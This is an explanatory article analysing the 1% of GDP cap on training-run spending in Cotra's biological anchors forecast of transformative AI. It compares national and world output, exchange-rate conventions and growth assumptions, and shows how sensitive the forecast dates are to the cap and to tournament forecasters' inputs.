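Whether this counts against Cotra depends on what the forecast is for. She called 1% the maximum that spending could reach, which suits a model of when someone could afford the compute. But she also uses the resulting date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, which requires someone to actually spend the money. Because spending in her model always rises to the cap, she is in effect forecasting that someone will spend the maximum.

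Cotra's cap is a single value, so the model's probabilities leave out any uncertainty about it. A modeller could include that uncertainty by giving the cap a range of values with a probability for each. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a related criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He thought the model was overconfident because Cotra used single values for other inputs, such as the rate at which compute gets cheaper.

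### What expected profits could justify

One can also argue that 1% is too low. Several of the tournament's forecasters thought spending would rise as AI created more value, or as wealthy rivals competed to develop it. Some thought AI might speed up its own development or the wider economy so much that the ceiling could rise without limit. Cotra's cap rises by only 3% a year, so it leaves out any faster growth that AI causes before becoming transformative.

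Cotra suggested a way to replace the comparison with past megaprojects. In her exchange with the reader of the draft, she wrote that there was a lot of room for a more detailed projection of what a firm would pay. She proposed first calculating how much value a transformative model would create for the world, which follows from her definition of such a model, and then estimating how much of that value the firm could keep as profit and how large the leading firm would be in each year. These numbers could be used to work out how much a rational firm should be willing to invest.

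As a rough example of such a calculation, suppose world output is $100 trillion and doubles every 25 years. A transformative model, as Cotra defined it on AXRP, would cut the doubling time to two and a half years. Output would then exceed its old path by about $29 trillion in the first year, $68 trillion in the second and $121 trillion in the third. If the firm kept 1% of this extra output as profit, it would earn about $2.2 trillion over the three years.

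If the project had one chance in ten of success, its expected profit before costs would be about $220 billion, or roughly 1% of US GDP. That money would have to cover the whole project, so by Cotra's ratio the firm could justify spending $22 billion to $110 billion on the final run, or 0.1% to 0.5% of GDP. A firm that expected to keep 10% of the extra output could justify ten times as much, or 1% to 5% of GDP.

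The result depends heavily on the share of the gains that the firm can keep and on its chance of success, and nobody knows either number well. Competitors with similar models would reduce the firm's share. The example also leaves out profits after the third year, which would raise the result, and the cost of producing the extra output, which would lower it. Expected profit can support a cap well above or well below 1%, so Cotra's suggestion would replace one uncertain percentage with several uncertain inputs. The advantage is that people could debate each input separately, and modellers could update the inputs as AI companies reported their revenue.

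The reader replied that the spending might well be "irrational", in the sense that nobody expected to recoup it on schedule. For example, one of Microsoft's owners got rich from the company and then chose to spend much of the money on global development, which did little for Microsoft's profits. If the money for transformative AI came from a budget for altruism or exploration, spending could exceed what a profit calculation would justify.

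Cotra agreed that this was possible but thought companies were more likely to spend less than the rational amount. Transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it, and companies might be unable to raise as much money as the expected profits would justify. If she was right, access to capital would set the limit, and evidence about cash, market values and borrowing would be a better guide to the cap than the Manhattan and Apollo programmes. She used that evidence only for the years up to 2040.

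### How confident Cotra was, and what changed in 2022

In the exchange about the cap, Cotra described herself as pretty uncertain. She had chosen national GDP over world output largely because it offered more reference points. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that, by her own account, she spent most of her time on how much compute a transformative model would need and relatively little on the three forecasts that determine when that compute becomes affordable, one of which is willingness to spend.

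Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI data for 2020 to 2025 and found that Cotra's forecast growth rate for spending was close to the actual rate. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was much further off, at about 30% a year against an actual 200%. The comparison doesn't test the cap, because Cotra forecast that spending wouldn't reach it until the 2040s.

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved Cotra's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that a cheaper kind of training might be enough, and had seen AI improve surprisingly fast. One factor that still pointed to a later date was the need for massive investment. None of these reasons involves a new cap on spending, and Hadshar still gives the cap as 1% of GDP when she compares Cotra's inputs,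 some of them from 2022, with the tournament's forecasts.

After a market downturn that hit technology companies especially hard, Cotra was a little less confident than in 2020 about the start of the spending path, a $1 billion training run by 2025.

She also changed her estimate of how much compute a dollar buys. In 2020 she had used the rental price of the V100, an Nvidia chip that was already becoming outdated. Its successor, the A100, delivered two to three times as much compute per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Together these corrections multiply the compute per dollar by 6 to 14. Her estimate for 2025 rose from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so a training run at the same 1% cap would have nearly ten times as much compute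 as she had assumed in 2020.

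## One percent of what: national GDP or world product

Cotra's cap is a share of one country's GDP. In the comments on her 2020 draft, the reader who had compared Alphabet with a government also questioned this choice. The companies that train AI models sell all over the world, and the reader expected their fortunes to depend more on the world economy than on any national economy. A cap based on world product would be at most two or three doublings higher, which would take another four to six years to reach if spending doubled every two years.

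The reader was unsure how global these companies would remain. Parts of the world economy might split off, with Alphabet serving every country except China, where the technology company Baidu would dominate. Even then, the reader thought the cap would be about four times as high.

Cotra, who had chosen national GDP for its reference points, replied that she had also considered gross world product (GWP), the total output of all countries in a year. Using GWP made her want to lower the percentage, because she expected cooperation to be weaker across the whole world than within a nation-sized group, even one that was not literally a nation.

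### One percent in dollars

To add up or compare the output of different countries, economists have to convert it into one currency. They can use market exchange rates, the rates at which currencies trade. But a dollar buys more in a country where prices are low. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates correct for this by comparing what the same basket of goods and services costs in each country and in the United States, as the Austrian research institute WIFO explains in *GDP per capita at purchasing-power parity by economy*. At PPP rates, a car, a hospital visit or a haircut counts at the same price in both countries being compared, according to *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead*, from the news site DCReport.

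US output is the same at PPP as at market rates, because the United States is the base for the comparison. China's 2025 output was more than twice as large at PPP. The table shows 1% of each total in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| 1% of | 2020 | 2025 | 2025 figure as a multiple of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP | 214 | 308 | 1.0 |
| China's GDP at market rates | 151 | 196 | 0.6 |
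| China's GDP at PPP | about 260 | 412 | 1.3 |
| GWP at market rates | 862 | 1,182 | 3.8 |
| GWP at PPP | 1,402 | 2,103 | 6.8 |

The world totals come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026). The national figures at market rates are averages of values from the IMF, the World Bank and the United Nations. China's PPP figure for 2025 comes from DCReport, and the 2020 figure is an estimate worked back from it using China's real growth and US inflation.

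Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives newer forecasts for 2026 at market rates, using the IMF's October figures. It puts US GDP at $32.64 trillion, China's at $21.55 trillion and GWP at just over $128 trillion. One percent of each would be $326 billion, $216 billion and about $1.28 trillion.

"The largest country" is the United States at market exchange rates but China at PPP, as was already true when Cotra wrote. Project Syndicate's *Who Has the World's Largest Economy?* reports a World Bank comparison that put China's 2017 output at $19.617 trillion at PPP and US output at $19.519 trillion. Cotra's model uses the US figure. Using China's GDP at PPP instead would have raised the 2020 cap by about a fifth and the 2025 cap by a third.

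The table also supports the reader's estimate of two to three doublings. In 2020, GWP was 4.0 times US GDP at market rates (two doublings) and 6.6 times at PPP (2.7 doublings). The reader's estimate of a fourfold increase without China is a little high at market rates, since the world excluding China produced 3.3 times as much as the United States.

### Why the percentage cannot move by itself

Cotra chose the percentage and the denominator together. A modeller who keeps her 1% but applies it to GWP raises the cap fourfold at market rates without any new evidence about what anyone would pay. The same dollar cap in 2020 would be 0.25% of GWP at market rates or 0.15% at PPP. Cotra didn't say how far she would have lowered the percentage if she had used GWP. Halving it, for example, would have doubled her cap at market rates.

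The Manhattan and Apollo programmes can't justify a cap of 1% of gross world product (GWP), because their percentages are shares of US GDP. A training run that cost 1% of GWP in 2025 would have cost 3.8% of US GDP. Relative to the US economy, that is more than the whole Apollo programme cost over fourteen years. If a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, as Cotra assumes, the whole project would have cost 8% to 38% of US GDP.

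Many countries could share such a bill, but they would have to agree to it, and Cotra expected that kind of cooperation to be weaker. A company can draw on the world economy without such an agreement, because it can collect revenue from customers and raise money from investors in many countries. The reader's objection is therefore stronger for a company than for a government, whose taxes come mainly from its own economy.

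However, a company whose revenue depends on the world economy can't necessarily spend 1% of world output. Suppose its yearly revenue equals 0.5% of GWP, or about $590 billion in 2025. A training run at 1% of US GDP would cost about half a year's revenue, while one at 1% of GWP would cost two years' revenue, before any spending on staff or experiments.

Cotra suggested a more detailed forecast, in which a modeller could tie the size of the leading firm either to the global economy or to the expected profits from smaller AI models. With the first method, the modeller would estimate the firm's starting budget from evidence about the firm and use GWP to determine how fast that budget grows.

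If a modeller adjusts the percentage so that the two caps start out equal, the choice of denominator matters much less, because the caps then diverge only as the two economies grow at different rates. The IMF expects real growth in 2031 of 1.8% in the United States and 2.4% in the world at market exchange rates. After 25 years at those rates, the cap based on GWP would be about 16% higher than the one based on US GDP, or a fifth of a doubling. If the modeller keeps 1% for both, the caps differ by two doublings from the start.

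Even the direction of this small difference is uncertain. From 2020 to 2025, the world economy grew slightly faster than the US economy in real terms. In dollars at market exchange rates, however, US output grew by 44% and world output by 37%, so the US share of GWP rose from 24.8% to 26.0%.

### Which exchange rate suits a training run

Market exchange rates are usually better than PPP for valuing a purchase of AI chips, though DCReport considers PPP far more useful for comparing living standards and economic power. A Chinese company that imports chips has to pay the world price and exchange its yuan for dollars at the market rate. At that rate, one percent of China's 2025 GDP would buy $196 billion worth of imported chips. The $412 billion in the PPP row adjusts for lower prices in China, which don't apply to imported chips.

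Other costs depend more on local prices. Construction labour, land and much of the electricity are bought in the country where the data centre is. Engineers' pay is partly local too, though the best AI researchers can move abroad. Cotra's cap excludes research salaries, however, because it covers only the compute for the final run.

An example shows how much these local costs could matter. In 2025 China's output at market rates was 48% of its output at PPP, so goods and services there cost on average about 48% of what they cost in the United States. Suppose that local goods and services make up 30% of a run's cost at US prices, and that China buys them at this average discount. A run that costs $100 billion in the United States would then cost $84 billion in China:

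**cost in China = $70 billion + 0.48 × $30 billion ≈ $84 billion**

At that price, the $196 billion would pay for a run that would cost $233 billion in the United States. This is more than the market-rate figure but well below 1% of US GDP. For 1% of China's GDP to buy as much as 1% of US GDP, local goods and services would have to make up about 70% of the run's cost. This seems unlikely, since most of the cost is hardware.

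PPP would become more relevant if a country made its own chips. A government could press domestic manufacturers to sell at close to cost, which would depend partly on local wages and power prices, but also on machines and materials that are traded internationally. If the country's chips were less efficient than the best on the world market, it would need more of them for the same run, which could cancel out the savings from lower prices.

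PPP is even harder to justify for a cap based on world output. A company that buys chips with foreign revenue has to convert that revenue at market rates, however much it would buy locally. Converting at PPP instead makes GWP 63% larger in 2020 and 78% larger in 2025, so a cap given as "1% of GWP" without naming the conversion is uncertain by 0.7 to 0.8 doublings.

Market rates have a disadvantage too, because totals in dollars change with exchange rates. According to the IMF, GWP rose in 2022 by 4% at market rates and by 11% at PPP, although real growth was similar on both measures. Forecasts in dollars therefore depend on assumed exchange rates. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that most exchange rates, adjusted for inflation, stay at their average levels of August 2026. A cap based on US GDP avoids this problem because US GDP is already measured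 in dollars.

### Inflation and the assumed growth rate

In nominal terms, meaning each year's own prices, 1% of US GDP rose from $214 billion in 2020 to $308 billion in 2025. Over those five years, prices rose by about 23%, and the economy grew by about 18% in real terms, meaning after removing inflation. In 2020 dollars, the 2025 cap was therefore about $251 billion.

Cotra's $1 billion figure for a 2025 training run is in 2020 dollars, or about $1.23 billion at 2025 prices. Comparing a run's cost at 2025 prices with her cap in 2020 dollars makes the run look closer to the cap than it is. The simplest way to avoid this is to divide the run's cost by the same year's nominal GDP, because inflation then affects both numbers equally.

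The cap also depends on the assumed growth rate. Cotra assumes 3% a year, which gives a cap of $243 billion for 2025, slightly below the correct figure of $251 billion. The US economy grew faster than 3% a year on average from 2020 to 2025, but this period began with the recovery from the pandemic. The IMF expects growth of 2.3% in 2026, 2.1% in 2027 and 1.8% in 2031.

If growth stayed at 1.8% from 2028 onwards, Cotra's cap would reach about $325 billion in 2040, in 2020 dollars, instead of $379 billion, a difference of less than a quarter of a doubling. By 2100 the cap would be about $0.9 trillion instead of $2.2 trillion, a difference of more than a full doubling. The growth assumption therefore matters little for a forecast in the 2040s but a good deal for the model's probabilities for the end of the century.

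The growth rate of GWP also depends on the currency conversion. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2031 when it weights countries by PPP and by 2.4% when it weights them at market rates. The PPP figure is higher because PPP gives more weight to economies with low prices, and several large ones, such as India and China, are growing faster than the rich countries. After 20 years, the cap would be about 15% higher at the PPP growth rate than at the market-rate one.

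Which country has the largest economy can also change. China's output at market rates is about two-thirds of US output in 2026. The IMF expects China to grow by 3.3% in 2031, 1.5 percentage points faster than the United States. If that gap persisted and the real exchange rate stayed the same, China would overtake the United States in the mid-2050s. Cotra's cap would then follow China's GDP. Spending in her model reaches the cap in the 2040s, so the change would affect only the later years of the forecast.

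### The denominators in other models

Forecasters have used both national and world output, and their percentages also apply to different kinds of spending.

| Model | Output used as the denominator | Spending compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Carey (2018) | US GDP | One AI experiment paid for by the US government |
| Cotra (2020) | GDP of the largest national economy, in practice the United States | Compute for the largest training run |
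| Epoch AI's study of training costs (2023) | US GDP in 2021 | One training run |
| Davidson's full model (2023) | GWP | Worldwide spending on compute, of which the largest run uses a fraction |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) | GWP | One training run |
| Epoch AI's GATE (2025) | World GDP, another name for GWP | All investment in the supply of compute |

Epoch AI's study keeps its threshold at $233 billion, which becomes a smaller share of GDP as the economy grows. That amount is 0.7% of the US GDP forecast for 2026.

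For models that use world output, readers also need to know whether it is converted at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP) before they can turn a percentage into dollars. For example, GATE predicts that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP. In 2025, 10% of world GDP was $11.8 trillion at market rates and $21.0 trillion at PPP, a difference equal to about 30% of US GDP.

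The phrase "1% of GDP" doesn't specify whether GDP is national or global, but a dollar figure can often identify which is meant. For a forecast that starts in 2020 or 2021, a cap of $200–240 billion suggests US GDP, $860–980 billion suggests gross world product (GWP) at market exchange rates, and $1.4–1.6 trillion suggests GWP at purchasing power parity (PPP).

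## How far the biological anchors dates move when the cap changes

Cotra's median date is not very sensitive to the cap. Raising the cap from 1% to 10% of GDP brings a median of 2052 forward by about three years, and lowering the cap to 0.1% delays it by three and a half. The cap matters much more for dates late in the century, after chips and algorithms have stopped improving.

These figures and the others below come from applying the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to a simpler version of her model, so they are not her own results. In the simpler version, spending stops abruptly at the cap and TAI requires a single known amount of compute.

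### While chips and algorithms keep improving

In Cotra's model, the cost of the largest run doubles every two years from 2025 and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Better algorithms also halve the compute that TAI requires every 2 to 3.5 years. At the fast end of that range, the yearly growth of affordable effective compute, measured in doublings, is:

**before spending reaches the cap: 0.5 (spending) + 0.4 (chips) + 0.5 (algorithms) = 1.4**

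**after spending reaches the cap: 0.04 (spending) + 0.4 (chips) + 0.5 (algorithms) = 0.94**

The 0.04 comes from GDP growth of 3% a year. Growth in effective compute therefore slows by a third when spending reaches the cap in 2042.

Between the start of 2025 and the start of 2052, effective compute doubles about 33.4 times, 24.3 times before spending reaches the cap and 9.1 times afterwards. If TAI requires exactly the effective compute reached at the start of 2052, its date changes with the cap as follows.

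| Cap | Year in which spending would reach it | Change in the 2052 date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of US GDP | 2035 | 3.5 years later |
| 0.5% of US GDP | 2040 | 1.1 years later |
| 1% of US GDP | 2042 | none |
| 1% of GWP at market exchange rates | 2046 | 2.1 years earlier |
| 1% of GWP at PPP | 2048 | 2.9 years earlier |
| 10% of US GDP | 2049 | 3.2 years earlier |
| No cap | – | 3.2 years earlier |

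When the cap binds both before and after the change, a short formula gives the result:

**years moved = doublings of the cap ÷ yearly doublings of effective compute**

A tenfold change in the cap is 3.3 doublings, which take 3.5 years at 0.94 doublings a year. Raising the cap to 10% brings this date forward by slightly less, 3.2 years, because the target becomes affordable late in 2048, before spending would reach 10% of GDP in the second half of 2049. Raising the cap above 10% would therefore not bring the date any further forward.

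Raising the cap matters even less if spending grows more slowly. With the 2.5-year doubling time that Hadshar lists as Cotra's input, spending doesn't reach 1% of GDP until 2047. Removing the cap would then bring the 2052 date forward by about 1.3 years, while cutting it to 0.1% would still delay the date by 3.5 years. Raising the cap also matters less if spending levels off smoothly as it approaches the cap. With a two-year doubling time, a 10% cap then brings the date forward by about 2.5 years instead of 3.2.

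The reader of Cotra's draft who proposed basing the cap on world output estimated that spending would take four to six years longer to reach that higher cap. The forecast date moves by only two to three years, because chips and algorithms keep improving while spending stays at the lower cap.

Slower algorithmic progress makes the cap more important. If the compute requirement halves every 3.5 years instead of every two, a tenfold cut in a binding cap delays the date by 4.6 years.

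### When chips and algorithms reach their limits

Cotra limits both kinds of progress. Compute stops getting cheaper at 10^24 FLOP per dollar, which at her rate of improvement happens in about 2078. Algorithms improve by at most two to five orders of magnitude in total, depending on how much compute TAI needed in the first place. As each kind of progress ends, it takes longer to make up for a lower budget.

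| What still improves once spending is at the cap | Yearly doublings of effective compute | Years gained by doubling the cap | Years gained by raising it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 0.94 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Chips only | 0.44 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 23 | 78 |

In the last row, the budget grows only as fast as GDP, and an economy growing 3% a year takes 78 years to become ten times as large.

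The applicable row depends on the compute requirement. Cotra used six hypotheses, or "anchors", which Epoch AI describes in its visual guide. The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation that all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model that runs on as much compute as the brain and has as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes.

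The other three anchors assume a neural network that runs on as much compute as the brain. They differ in the network's "horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. A short horizon is between one second and about 17 minutes, a medium one is up to about 12 days, and a long one is up to about 32 years.

The next table shows when the central estimate for each anchor becomes affordable under three caps. It assumes that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two years until the total reduction reaches two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, four for the long-horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor.

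| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Cap of 0.1% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 2040 | 2037 | 2037 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2042 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2051 | 2044 | 2043 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 2062 | 2055 | 2049 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2150 | 2077 | 2070 |

Raising the cap above 1% doesn't change the dates for the three cheapest anchors, because their training runs become affordable before spending reaches that level. It brings the date for the medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight, forward by less than a year. Lowering the cap to 0.1% delays that date by almost seven years, because algorithms reach their limit in 2045 and after that only better chips can bring the training cost under the cap.

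Lowering the cap from 1% to 0.1% of GDP delays the evolution anchor's training run by more than 70 years. With a 1% cap, the country can afford the run just before chips stop improving. With a 0.1% cap, its budget still has to double about three times after that point, and only economic growth can raise it.

These long delays change the model's probabilities only modestly. According to Epoch AI, the model gives a 10% probability of TAI by 2031 and a 50% probability by 2052, so the probability rises by roughly two percentage points a year. Moving the dates by three and a half years would therefore change the probability for 2050 by about five to seven points.

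The probability reaches 78% by 2100, 28 points more than in 2052. Over those years, cheaper chips and economic growth increase the affordable compute by nearly four orders of magnitude, or about seven points per order of magnitude. A tenfold change in the cap changes affordable compute by one order of magnitude, so it would change the probability for 2100 by something like seven points, about the same as for 2050. However, a few more years of progress can make up for a lower cap in 2050 but not in 2100.

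### Tests with other ceilings and other inputs

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a short replication of Cotra's work, tries two lower caps on the cost of the largest training run. The first is $1 billion, or a hundred-thousandth of world GDP. The second is $100 billion, or a thousandth of world GDP, which is about half of Cotra's cap in 2020. Because of the cost of capital, the replication treats spending above $100 billion as unlikely unless human-level AI has arrived or is close.

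It also leaves out algorithmic progress, on the assumption that by the time AI labs have as much compute as nature used, their algorithms will probably be about as efficient as nature's. Cotra thought this assumption reasonable. Without algorithmic progress, however, the ceiling matters more. If chip trends continue and the economy grows 3% a year, the compute that a fixed share of GDP can buy grows by 35% a year. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between the two ceilings amounts to about 15 years once spending is close to both. In Cotra's model, where chips and algorithms both improve, a hundredfold change in a binding cap amounts to about seven years.

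Marius Hobbhahn also re-estimated Cotra's model in 2022. He tried to change as few inputs as possible and listed no change to spending or its cap. In his best guess, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5. He thought a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computing speed, while Cotra's central estimate was ten times the brain's speed. He also gave more weight to the short- and medium-horizon anchors and less to the evolution and genome anchors. These changes make the forecast earlier, but he also expected the price of compute to halve every 2.8 years instead of every 2.5, which makes it later.

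Together these changes moved the median from about 2052 to 2036. A more aggressive set of inputs gave 2032. His personal estimate, which allowed for wars, pandemics and other disruptions that the model leaves out, was 2041. In December 2023 he added that his median was now 2030 or sooner.

A 1% cap has little effect on any of these medians. On Cotra's spending path, the largest training run costs about $45 billion in 2036, when 1% of frontier GDP is more than $330 billion. Even a 0.1% cap, which spending would reach in 2035, would delay Hobbhahn's best-guess median by only about five months.

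### The forecasting tournament's inputs

Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provide a more sceptical set of inputs for Cotra's model. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risks forecast, among other things, the price of compute, the efficiency of image classifiers, and the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* also uses the spending forecasts to infer how fast spending would grow in Epoch AI's model.

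Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and left everything else unchanged, including the compute requirement and the 1% cap. About 30 superforecasters had answered each question. For every input, the aggressive column in the table uses the end of their 90% range that favours early TAI, and the conservative column uses the opposite end.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Aggressive | Conservative |
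|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 (superforecasters: 2024) | $1bn | $35m | $70m | $10m |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Years for the compute requirement to halve | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability that someone can afford TAI by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
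| The same by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date for TAI | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

The outer columns probably make the range too wide, because the superforecasters are unlikely to have been wrong in the same direction on every input.

The median moved by 40 years although the cap stayed at 1%. Hadshar found that the growth rate of spending contributed most, followed by the price of compute. A rough calculation shows why. In 2050 the largest run costs about $510 billion on Cotra's inputs, where the cap already limits spending, and about $275 million on the superforecasters' inputs, a gap of 11 doublings. The superforecasters also assume slower progress in chips, which widens the gap in compute by another three doublings.

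Algorithmic progress can't close this gap, because by then it has reached or nearly reached its limits for most anchors. On the superforecasters' inputs, spending and chips together add only 0.36 doublings a year, so 14 doublings take about 38 years. The limits also explain why Hadshar's results barely changed when she slowed the superforecasters' algorithmic progress from a halving every 1.6 years to one every 2.7 years. Algorithms would still reach the same limits, only later, and for most anchors well before 2090.

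On the superforecasters' median inputs, the cap has no effect before 2100, when the largest run still costs less than a hundredth of the cap. Spending doubles every 8.4 years, which is growth of almost 9% a year and nearly three times as fast as the economy, but it starts so far below the cap that it would not reach 1% of GDP until the 2190s. Even on the aggressive inputs, it would not get there until about 2135. A modeller using the median inputs could cut the cap to 0.01% of GDP without changing any of the probabilities for this century.

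On the individual inputs, the tournament's experts were about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra than the superforecasters were, but the two groups' inputs mostly produced similar results. The exception was the experts' most aggressive set of inputs, which gave a 51% probability by 2050, higher than Cotra's own.

The superforecasters themselves thought TAI was less likely than the 2090 median implies. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% probability of TAI by 2070, with TAI defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. They evidently disagreed with more of the model than its spending and price forecasts, and Hadshar doubts that they would have accepted its assumptions.

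### How the cost forecasts have fared

The superforecasters' $35 million forecast for the end of 2024 proved too low within months, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Their median forecast for 2030 was about $100 million, and the high end of their range was $250 million. At the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues measured, the cost of the largest training run would have passed $100 million in 2024 and $250 million in 2025.

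All of them made their forecasts before ChatGPT's release and Microsoft's largest investments in OpenAI. But Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as compute, so the money for a run well above $250 million was available three years before the tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, has since scored its short-term questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* looks at four AI benchmarks, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters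 had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%.

Individual forecasters also did worse than a simple rule that continued the existing trend. This matters for the cost forecasts because many of the forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor instead of extending earlier growth. But the rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, so its success isn't strong evidence about spending.

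Errors in the early forecasts also affect the later ones. Hadshar inferred the 8.4-year doubling time from the superforecasters' figures for 2024 and 2050, and the 2024 figure was already wrong. She gave their spending forecasts almost no weight in her own estimate. She assumed a $650 million run in 2025, spending that doubles every three years, and faster algorithmic progress than Cotra expected, and got a probability of about 53% for 2050. On that path, spending would not reach 1% of GDP until 2054. She thought the cap should probably be lower than 1%, but lowering it would have affected her 2050 result only if she had lowered it considerably.

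### Which inputs matter more than the cap

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had reviewed Hadshar's comparison, thought the exercise left out the most important input to Cotra's model, the compute requirement, which the tournament had not asked about. He also considered it the model's most subjective input. If he replaced only that input with a value he considered reasonable, the median came out at around 2030. A more extreme choice in the other direction could push the date as far into the future as one liked.

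Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective and mattered more than the other inputs. But she pointed out that the other inputs still matter to anyone who doesn't share Kokotajlo's view of the requirement. With Cotra's estimates of the requirement, the median moves from 2050 to 2090 when the tournament's forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms replace Cotra's. Another participant added that the tournament's inputs would make even Kokotajlo's date noticeably later, because spending would hardly grow.

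Both positions follow from the arithmetic. While chips and algorithms are improving, dividing the compute requirement by ten moves the date about three and a half years earlier, the same as multiplying a binding cap by ten. The requirement matters more because people disagree about it far more. The central estimates for the short- and long-horizon anchors alone differ by a factor of 100,000, whereas the proposed caps are mostly within about a factor of ten of each other.

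The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values that gave 2052. It leaves out the limits on algorithmic progress, and including them would make most of the delays longer.

| Change | Effect on the 2052 date |
|---|---|
| Compute requirement 100,000 times lower | 15 years earlier |
| Largest run costs $35 million in 2025 and spending doubles every 8.4 years | 10 years later |
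| Compute requirement halves every 3.5 years instead of every two | 8 years later |
| Price of compute halves every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5 | 5 years later |
| Cap of 0.1% of GDP instead of 1% | 3.5 years later |
| Cap of 10% of GDP instead of 1% | 3 years earlier |
| Cap of 1% of GWP instead of 1% of US GDP | 2 to 3 years earlier |

The ranking depends partly on how much each input is changed, but the cap has the smallest effect even though it changes by a factor of ten in the table. How fast spending rises, and from what starting point, has about three times as much effect as the cap.

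According to the Astral Codex Ten post, the highest and lowest anchors for the compute requirement roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. This doesn't contradict Kokotajlo, who wanted to move the whole range down instead of narrowing it around the same centre.

According to the post, most of the error in Cotra's dates came from her estimate of algorithmic progress, and correcting that input alone would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations. Faster algorithmic progress also makes the cap less important. At the actual rate Crox reports, a threefold gain each year, effective compute would double about twice a year even with spending at the cap. A tenfold change in a binding cap would then move the date by about 1.6 years instead of 3.5, as long as algorithms kept improving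 at that rate.

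## 2022 and 2023: the cap passes into other models

After 2020, forecasters who needed a limit on training costs could borrow Cotra's, argue for a different one, or do without a percentage.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser used no cap in *AI and Compute* (2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with the same title as OpenAI's 2018 analysis. They extrapolated the cost of the largest training runs until it rivalled US GDP. As in Carey's forecast, the exact ceiling hardly matters when costs rise that steeply, because at the growth rate Carey estimated, they would go from 1% of GDP to 100% in only two to three years.

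This kind of extrapolation shows that the trend must end soon, but not how much anyone would pay. In its 2023 study of training costs, Epoch AI notes that the CSET report and Cotra's both pointed to much slower growth in spending during the 2020s.

### When a run would cost $233 billion

In the Epoch AI study, Ben Cottier used Cotra's 1% to set a threshold of $233 billion, and estimated when the compute for a single training run would cost more than that. He was highly uncertain about the true limits to spending and gave no new argument for 1%. A run at the threshold would have cost nine-tenths of Alphabet's 2021 revenue, which was about $258 billion.

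Developers rarely publish what they pay for training, so Cottier calculated the cost of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 from the compute they used:

**hardware cost = training compute ÷ (FLOP/s per dollar × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of use before replacement)**

He assumed that developers achieve 35% of a chip's peak speed and replace their chips after two years. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, this gives a cost of $700,000 based on the average price trend for chips, or $1.1 million based on the price of the chips that OpenAI used. Electricity would add about a fifth.

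Across all the systems, costs grew about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude). Among 25 unusually large systems released since late 2015, costs grew only 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude). These trends can't both continue for long, because by 2030 the average notable system would cost about $350 million and an unusually large one only $80 million.

The slower trend partly reflects one early outlier. Cottier estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million in 2017, and no system in his main dataset cost more for about four years. A trend that starts with such an expensive system looks flatter than one that starts a little later.

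To find when costs would reach the threshold, he used a simple formula:

**year = starting year + (log₁₀ of the threshold − log₁₀ of the starting cost) ÷ orders of magnitude of growth a year**

The most expensive system in his data was Minerva, a Google language model from mid-2022, at $3.27 million. The threshold of $233 billion was 4.86 orders of magnitude higher. If costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, they would reach it in 2032, about ten years later.

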